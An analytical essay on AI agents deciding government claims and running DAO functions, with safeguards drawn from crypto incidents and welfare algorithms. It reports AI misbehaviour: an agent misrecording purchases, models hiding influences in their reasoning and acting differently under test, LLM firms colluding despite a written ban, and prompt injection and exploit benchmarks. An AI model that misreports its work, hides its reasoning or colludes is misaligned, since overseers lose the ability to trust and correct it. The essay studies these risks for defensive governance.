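Vendo resisted the journalists' tricks but struggled with the number of their requests. It lost track of orders, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference. An office could avoid this failure by running a separate copy of its agent for each application. Someone would still have to pay for the copies and handle the cases they referred to staff.

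Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for public services where this may already be happening. They define flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests that AI causes and that strains the service. Their definition of an agent includes ordinary chatbots with tools such as web search. They used language models to search 13 areas of government in 12 countries, which produced 2,288 candidate services, and people checked the cases before including them. A case had to meet three conditions:

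- AI could plausibly make requests to that service cheaper or easier.
- Official statements, actions or another good source showed a change in demand.
- The government or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI.

Only 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions passed. Requests had become more complex in 76 of them, more numerous in 50, and both in 42. In 87 percent of the cases, AI had helped people write text with little effort, and they handled the rest themselves. Some German social courts largely blamed AI for a 55 percent rise in cases in 2025, and some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. Most people seemed to be acting in good faith, but some in Brazil used AI-generated medical certificates to claim disability benefits.

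Officials attributed the surge to AI in 58 cases, and only outside sources did in the other 26. Schmitz and colleagues argue that if AI were not involved, many separate bodies would all have had to make the same mistake. That is a fair argument, but the mistakes might not be independent. An understaffed court has an obvious reason to blame a fashionable technology for its backlog. Some of the increases also began before ChatGPT appeared. The researchers accept that their data cannot show how much of any surge AI caused. They may also have missed cases, since AI-written answers are hard to spot on a form with short boxes.

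The most exposed services are those where a successful request is worth a lot of money and the paperwork used to deter people, such as courts and tax offices. Suppose a claim has a 10 percent chance of winning €500, so it is worth €50 on average. If preparing it takes €80 worth of time, few people will file it. A chatbot that cuts this to €5 makes the claim worth filing, even though it is no more likely to succeed.

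A €60 fee would deter these claims again, and an office that already takes payments could introduce it quickly. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests for this reason. But the fee would also stop someone who has an excellent claim but only €20. It would do little to deter a 4,000-page submission from someone who can pay, and many jurisdictions prohibit fees for welfare applications. Schmitz and colleagues found moderate strain so far. They expect governments to cope, but mostly by making services harder to use, because better forms and identity systems take years to build.

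Some of the extra demand is a benefit of AI, not an attack. Governments often budget assuming that many eligible people will never apply. A chatbot that could explain a Robodebt notice and write the appeal would have added to the tribunal's workload but also saved its user from paying an unlawful debt.

In 21 of the 84 cases, governments responded with AI tools of their own, usually for a single step such as sorting public comments. If agents read everything an office receives, a flood of requests also gives attackers many more chances to try prompt injection.

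### Searching for flaws becomes cheap

AI also makes it cheaper to find mistakes in the software that an agent or a DAO relies on. Several benchmarks measure this for smart contracts. In December 2025, researchers working with Anthropic published SCONE-bench, which uses 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited. The ten models they tested between them exploited 51 percent of these contracts in a simulation.

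OpenAI and two blockchain companies followed in February 2026 with EVMBench, which contains 120 flaws from 40 past security audits. The best agent found 45.6 percent of the flaws and exploited 72.2 percent of a selected subset. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) found that the detection results were unstable and that a different model came first at exploitation. The models may also have seen some of these past audits during training.

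*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents using 541 real attacks on nine blockchains. Agents work on a copy of the blockchain as it stood at the time, so their attacks don't take anyone's money. The best scores were 37.5 percent for detecting flaws, 43.7 percent for exploiting them and 23.4 percent for repairing them. The top agent, using GPT-5.5, took $57.4 million in simulated money across 200 cases, at a cost of $2.39 per case, or about $478 in all. Companies have since released stronger models, so today's agents would probably score higher.

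An actual attacker would earn a far worse return, because SCONE-bench includes only contracts with exploitable flaws, and most contracts have none. In a more realistic test from the same study, agents searched 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. They found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. The search cost $3,476 with GPT-5, so on average each contract cost $1.22 to check and returned $1.30.

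Searching contracts for flaws, like buying votes in a DAO, is profitable only if the expected takings exceed the cost. At $1.22 a contract, the search barely broke even. If the cost fell by 90 percent, an attacker could profit from contracts holding a tenth as much money, so being small would protect a project less. A lower cost may also make it profitable to search for flaws in an office's online forms or for wording that gets a claim past its agent.

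Defenders can run the same search at the same price before anyone deposits money. But they have to find every flaw, while an attacker needs only one. Suppose a contract has three flaws and each search has an independent 45.6 percent chance of finding each one. An attacker finds at least one 84 percent of the time, and a defender finds all three only 9 percent of the time. Repeating the search with different models would improve the defender's chances. Repairs are slower, and Compound's members had to wait a week to fix their flaw. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) also caution in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that AI detection has worked best in controlled settings with plenty of training data.

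### One official or one model

Some ways of corrupting a human official don't work on an AI agent, which has no debts to pay off and no family to threaten. A human official who takes a bribe usually controls only one caseload, and the next official may refuse the money and call the police. But if 50 offices use the same model with similar instructions, a message that deceives one agent will probably deceive many of the others.

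Suppose a fraudster spends $20,000 finding a false story that works, each successful claim pays $1,000, and each office notices the fraud after paying five claims. The fraudster would collect $5,000 from a single office and lose $15,000 overall, but would collect $250,000 if the same story worked on 50 offices. If the first office to notice could warn the others immediately, a fraudster who went from office to office would again lose money. A fraudster who filed all 250 claims on the same day might still profit, unless the offices waited before paying.

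Failed attempts to manipulate an AI agent leave less evidence than failed attempts to bribe an official. Someone who offers a bribe risks being reported the first time. Anyone who can buy access to the model an agent runs on can practise manipulating it privately, and the offices that use it may never see the failed attempts. Keeping an office's instructions secret makes this practice less accurate, but it also makes it harder for honest applicants to learn how the office decides.

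Using different models would make an attack harder to repeat, but decisions for people with the same circumstances would be less consistent. A shared model lets every office benefit from a repair at once, whereas 50 officials would each need a warning and some might forget it. But the offices would have to test the repair on ordinary claims first, as with any other change to the model.

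## Which safeguards have worked, and would they hold for AI agents?

Delays, emergency freezes and trials have each limited real harm, but only where someone was watching and had the power to act. Most of these safeguards would also work on an AI agent if an office adapted them. The main difficulty is that an agent may make thousands of small decisions a day, too many for anyone to examine each one as they would a large payment from a DAO's treasury.

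### Delays and vetoes

A timelock gives people time to notice a bad decision, but they also need a way to stop it, such as a vote or a veto. In early 2026, members of Reserve, a platform for tokens backed by other assets, stopped a proposal to replace two core contracts of one of its tokens with unverified code. The token, hyUSD, had been dormant for over a year. Hypernative says its monitoring software alerted ABC Labs, Reserve's main developer, as soon as the proposal appeared. ABC Labs investigated the proposer and the new code, then warned members on Telegram. The members committed enough tokens against the proposal to outweigh the attacker, who gave up within 24 hours.

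Hypernative has a commercial reason to credit the alert, because it sells the monitoring software and Reserve's developer is a customer. The attacker also had much less to gain than at BonkDAO, and may have given up sooner for that reason. The hyUSD contracts held about $80,000, plus some staked tokens.

Hypernative blames BonkDAO's loss partly on its lack of a timelock. But proposal 76 had been public for six days, and a timelock's extra few days would have helped only if somebody had looked at the proposal. A timelock is probably most useful when an alert goes out as it begins.

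Delays also hold up decisions that members want. After a vote in May 2026 to release some recovered money, Arbitrum DAO still needed about 35 days to complete the process, according to Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO Approves $70M ETH Release Despite Court Imposed Restraining Order*. The timelock contracts that enforce these delays can also have bugs. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (24 May 2026) describes a flaw in Arbitrum's timelock contract that could have removed the right to submit proposals to it. A council with emergency powers fixed the flaw without waiting for a vote.

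If an agent decided 2,000 benefit claims a day and each decision waited a week before taking effect, 14,000 decisions would be waiting at any time. Reading each one for five minutes would take almost 1,200 hours. The applicant is the person most likely to read a decision carefully, so an office could pay approved claims at once but delay refusals and debt collection until the applicant has had time to object. This works only if the notice reaches the applicant, and under Robodebt some notices did not.

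A veto works better for changes to the agent's instructions than for individual claims, because the changes are fewer and each affects many people. Whoever holds the veto can also block a necessary repair, so the office would need a way to override it.

### Emergency freezes

In May 2025 an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui's validators edited a configuration file so their computers would reject transactions from the attacker's wallet, as Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui’s decentralization to the test* explains. They did this without a vote, trapping $162 million. Jakobson reports in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* that validators representing more than 90 percent of the staked tokens voted a week later to return the money.

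Arbitrum gives its emergency powers to a Security Council of 12 people, nine of whom must agree. On 20 April 2026 the council froze 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, from a $292 million theft from Kelp DAO, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council's notice about this freeze, describes three steps, which it carried out as a single operation:

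1. The council changed a contract on Ethereum that passes messages to Arbitrum, adding a function that could send a transaction in someone else's name.
2. It used the function to move the attacker's ether to a holding address.
3. It restored the original contract.

Critics object that a freeze restores the central control that blockchains were supposed to remove. Four Pillars, a blockchain research firm, asks whether a network can be called censorship-resistant if validators and a foundation can block anyone's assets in an emergency. Aryan Sheikhalian, an investor quoted by Jakobson, warns that "freeze first, govern later" makes it easier to intervene again in less deserving cases. On Arbitrum's forum, several people who supported the freeze still pointed out that no published rule limited when the council could use this power. One asked for "explicit scope, sunset clauses, and transparency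 frameworks".

This objection is right that Arbitrum's council has this power, but sometimes wrong about when the council got it. The council could already change core contracts before the theft, and the freeze only made that obvious. Arbitrum did add one check by requiring a vote of the whole DAO to release the ether. That check is weaker than it looks, since the council could presumably change the contract again with the same nine signatures.

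The freeze also let courts act on the ether, which no court could have reached while the thief held it. Lawyers for people with unpaid judgments against North Korea obtained a restraining order over the ether, arguing that North Korean hackers had controlled it. The theft's victims therefore had to compete with these creditors for the money. About 91 percent of the DAO's votes favored releasing it to a recovery fund, but The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) explains that the order could block the transfer. The Defiant's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH* reports that a court then let the DAO vote on sending the ether to Aave, a lending service that the theft had left with as much as $230 million in bad debt.

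The council used its power again in October 2026, after a theft from the exchange Binance. Cabral's *Binance lifts crypto withdrawal freeze as '$6.3bn theft recovery complete'* (2026) puts the theft at $6.3 billion. The council froze a tiny part of this, 8,426 ether and about 74.6 million ARB, which Binance then asked the DAO to return. 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) reports that Binance promised to cover, without limit, any legal costs of the council's members and others, and that it counted more than $3 billion frozen across the industry. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that the vote had reached its quorum by 2 December, with a delay of at least 18 days to follow once it closed. DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto* reports that Binance also obtained a worldwide freezing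 order from courts in Abu Dhabi.

For an AI agent, the equivalent of a freeze is cutting off its access to payments and records. The office's own systems should do this, so that the freeze works even if the agent ignores an instruction to stop. Stopping everything could leave people without rent money, so existing payments should continue while new refusals and debt collection pause. Arbitrum's council was able to act in the name of the thief's wallet, but an official who can pause an agent shouldn't also be able to act in its name, because that would give the official more power to abuse.

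### Spending caps and the right to leave

A spending cap limits how much money one decision, or all decisions in a month, can move. In BonkDAO's case, the buyer spent about $4.1 million on votes by Hypernative's estimate, a little less than most reports give. If resale recovered 80 percent of this, the raid cost about $820,000. With a cap of $500,000 a month, the attacker would have lost money on the first successful vote and would have had to keep control for a second month to profit, while members could see what was happening. The cap has to cover all proposals together, or an attacker can submit 40 at once. Raising the cap must also take longer than spending within it. A cap also prevents a DAO from making a large legitimate payment quickly.

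The right to leave protects members who lose a vote. Moloch DAO, which began funding work on Ethereum in 2019, let members who had not voted for a proposal withdraw their share of the treasury before it took effect. In September 2023, holders of more than half of the tokens in Nouns DAO left with about $27 million. Some were traders who had bought tokens for less than their share of the treasury. Such exits are expensive for a project, but allowing them removes one motive for raiding the treasury, since a buyer can collect a fair share without taking anyone else's.

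Leaving protects only the members who are paying attention. If 1,000 members own equal shares of $20 million and 30 of them notice a malicious proposal and leave, those 30 together save $600,000 and the others can lose everything. Exit functions also add code that can fail, and the attacker in The DAO used a bug in one.

A cap would work well for an agent that buys things, provided the payment system enforces it and the agent can't change it. It should limit the total as well as each purchase, because Claudius's losses came from many small concessions that a cap on each purchase would not have prevented. For benefits, claims made after the cap is reached should go to staff. If the system refused them, people who applied in December would lose money they were entitled to because others had applied in March.

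The right to leave barely transfers to public offices, because a claimant cannot leave with a share of the welfare budget. The closest substitute is a right to have a person decide the claim instead, which is useful only if it doesn't mean waiting much longer.

### Mandates that expire

An expiry date mainly protects against inattention, because it makes an institution decide again whether to delegate a power even if nobody has complained. Arbitrum DAO lent votes to Event Horizon's pool for one year but took most of them back three months early, so in that case the power to recall the votes mattered more than the end date.

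Renewal can become a formality. In 2001 the US Congress put an expiry date on 16 surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It kept renewing the other two until they lapsed in 2020.

An agent's mandate could expire on a fixed date or when the supplier replaces the model, whichever comes first. Before renewing it, the office would have to publish the error rate in a random sample of recent decisions. This works only if the office could manage without the agent. If it has dismissed the staff who used to decide claims, it will have to renew the mandate however high the error rate is.

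### Trials before launch

Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, a welfare algorithm, because of its trial results. The algorithm scored applications for social assistance and selected which ones to investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find more invalid applications among them and avoid bias. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the system used 15 data points, an employee checked the applications it selected, and the city would decide after the pilot whether this was better for residents.

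Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyzes the results, using totals that the city calculated from its own records. The first version gave different answers about bias depending on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
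| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against people without Dutch citizenship, but the last shows that a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. If the true rate of problems differs between two groups, no imperfect model can make all these measures equal for both. Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

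The city then reweighted the training data. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from everyone else. It did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. On earlier applications, this almost removed the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups.

From June to August 2023 the city used the revised model on live applications, and the bias reversed. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22 percent more often than men. It also led to more investigations, and its flags were hardly more accurate than those of staff. The threshold for flagging was probably too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while staff had normally flagged about 7 percent of people. A higher threshold would have reduced the number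 of flags, but the low threshold doesn't explain why the bias reversed. Chance may explain part of the reversal, since the trial lasted only three months.

Amsterdam shelved Smart Check in November 2023, after spending what Rainforest Journalism Fund calls "a vast amount of time and money". The pilot still worked as a safeguard. Amsterdam had said in advance that the pilot would decide the system's future, and it kept to that. In Australia, the Robodebt pilots showed that most recipients never made contact, but the government went ahead.

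The pilot's one avoidable weakness was that the model replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the model with staff on the same applications. Lighthouse Reports had found that staff were biased too, in different ways. Running both side by side would have cost more but would have shown which was fairer.

An office can test an agent on thousands of old claims in an afternoon without affecting anyone. Those claims won't contain the hidden instructions and invented stories that people will write once they know an agent is reading. Some models also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. A small live trial, in which staff decide the same claims without seeing the agent's answers, would catch more problems. The office would have to repeat at least part of the trial each time the model changed.

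### Letting software approve and people refuse

An office can let software grant straightforward claims and send every other claim to a person. Canada's immigration department began using a version of this in 2018 for some visitor visas. The software can find that a routine applicant meets the eligibility requirements, but it can't refuse an application or recommend refusal. An officer still checks for things like a criminal record.

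Suppose 1,000 people apply for a benefit and an agent approves 700 of them, 10 wrongly. Staff decide the other 300 claims, so nobody is denied a benefit because of a machine's mistake alone. The office has to accept the 10 wrong payments. It should also limit its power to reclaim them from people who told the truth, or the approvals may become debts years later, as happened to Gregory Saltzman in Michigan.

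People whom the agent doesn't approve can still be worse off. They wait longer, and an official who knows the agent passed over a claim may suspect fraud. An office could reduce that suspicion by mixing some claims that the agent would have approved, unmarked, into the officials' pile. If the agent approves native speakers' letters more readily, everyone else will face more questions. The office could check for this by comparing approval rates between groups.

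Fraudsters would target automatic approvals, so random checks and a cap on the amount are still necessary. The method also fails where approving one person's request harms someone else. Approving a complaint about a post removes another user's work, and awarding a contract rejects the other bidders. In Australian aged care, placing someone at level 2 approves a package but also refuses levels 3 to 8, so a human would have to be able to raise the level.

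### What recourse against an agent needs

Someone who appeals against an agent's decision needs the office to have kept a record of it. The record should contain:

- the exact text and files the agent received, including anything a human reader would not see on the page
- the office's instructions, the model version and its settings
- the results of any searches or database checks
- what the agent decided and what it then did

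Plöschberger and colleagues count traceable records among the strengths of DAOs that banks could copy. They also warn about the Tornado Cash attack, where nobody checked that the code members had approved was the code that ran. An office could protect against this by storing a digital fingerprint of an AI agent's approved instructions and comparing it with a fingerprint of the instructions in use. If a supplier runs the model on its own computers, the office has to trust the supplier about which version is running.

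The office should delete all this once the time for appeals has passed, because keeping it costs money and creates a large store of sensitive information. But a short limit on appeals would mostly protect the office, since Robodebt's victims sometimes learned of a debt years afterwards.

A named official should also answer for the agent's decisions. That official needs the authority to suspend the agent, change its instructions and refuse a new version, or they will be blamed for decisions they can't control. Reviewers, who can be different people, need the power to replace a result, which Australia's aged care delegates lack. Reviewers also need information that the agent didn't have, such as a conversation with the applicant, because people who only check a computer's work often miss its errors.

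Reversing a decision can mean repaying money, restoring an account or correcting what the office told other agencies. Tribunals corrected Robodebt debts one at a time, but after finding one error, an office with good records could search for every claim with the same feature and decide those again. This would also save reviewers' time. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies.

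### Can anyone rely on an agent's reasons?

An agent can give fluent reasons for any decision, but these may leave out what affected it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 only 39 percent. Similarly, an agent deciding benefits claims might be influenced by an applicant's foreign name and not mention it in its reasons.

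In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the problem without planting hints. They asked models whether one thing was larger or later than another, then asked the reverse. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o mini did this in 13 percent of the pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning did so in 0.04 percent. Newer models may be better still, though the two studies measure different things, since a model can answer consistently and still leave a hint out of its stated reasoning.

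A model's written reasoning seems more trustworthy on hard tasks. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models had trouble hiding what they were doing when they had to write out the steps to solve a problem. Many benefit claims are easy enough for a model to decide without writing anything, so the reasons it writes for those claims could have played no part in its decision.

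In the 2026 test of a small model on DAO proposals, Rizvi recorded the model's stated confidence. It averaged 0.946 out of 1 when the model correctly rejected the forbidden clause and 0.950 when the model accepted it. The model also wrote about a third more reasoning when it accepted the clause, which Rizvi interprets as a cover story. Only three runs went wrong this way, too few to support that interpretation, but they illustrate that a long and confident explanation can accompany a mistake.

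An office can make an agent's stated reasons useful without knowing what went on inside the model. It can require that the reasons justify the decision on their own, and cancel the decision if they don't. It can also test them. If an agent refuses a claim because the applicant gave no proof of address, the office can add a valid proof to a copy of the file and run it again. If the agent still refuses, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete. The office could give applicants a similar guarantee by promising to pay anyone who fixes the problems listed in the refusal. None of this would reveal a bias that affects only the agent's choice between two defensible answers, so auditors would still need to run repeated tests with changed names.

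### Written bans and enforced penalties

Telling an agent in writing not to do something may have little effect if its goal rewards doing it. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model meant to maximize profit, repeatedly chose how much of each of two products to make. Making more of a product lowers its price, so the firms can earn more if each leaves one product to the other. They couldn't talk to each other, but both could see past prices and quantities.

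The researchers compared three sets of rules, with 90 runs of each. In the first, nothing restrained the firms. In the second, their instructions included a fixed text forbidding collusion and dividing up the market. In the third, a conventional program monitored the market for signs of collusion and imposed penalties from a published list. A firm first got a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 percent of its profit for the round, and in the worst cases a suspension. Firms that resumed competing could earn credits that reduced their fines. The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone and in pairs.

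| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average level of collusion, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Penalties reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. The written ban made little difference overall, and two GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with it than without it. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, with at least one of these in 81 of the 90 runs.

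The comparison somewhat favors the penalties. The researchers chose the size of the fines and credits after trying several versions, then ran new final tests, while the ban was a single fixed text. Firms facing penalties also got a notice every round with their current status and advice on recovering from a penalty, so some of the improvement may have come from the notices. Runs with the notices but no fines would separate the two effects. The program also looked for much the same patterns that the researchers used to score collusion, so firms could have learned to avoid those patterns and collude in some other way. The researchers acknowledge this risk with fixed thresholds.

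Their theory of why penalties work is simple. Let p be the chance that the program catches and punishes collusion, S the size of the penalty and G the extra profit from colluding. Collusion stops paying when

p × S ≥ G

If colluding earns an extra $1,000 and the program catches it a quarter of the time, the penalty has to be at least $4,000.

These results seem to conflict with Katz and Zamir's finding that models follow the law more strictly than people do. The results probably differ because Katz and Zamir's models only had to decide a case, while the firms had a profit goal that conflicted with the ban. A benefits office could create the same conflict by telling its agent to obey the law and cut spending by 10 percent. Dropping the savings target might then do more good than a stricter ban.

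Fines worked in the simulation because they reduced the profits that the models were trying to increase. An agent in a benefits office has no profits to lose. The office could instead fine the agent's supplier, whose staff care about money, or use ordinary software to block the forbidden act. For example, a payment system could refuse to create a debt unless the file contained evidence of earnings for each fortnight. That would have stopped Robodebt's averaging, regardless of the instructions. It would also block some debts that people really owe, which an official could review.
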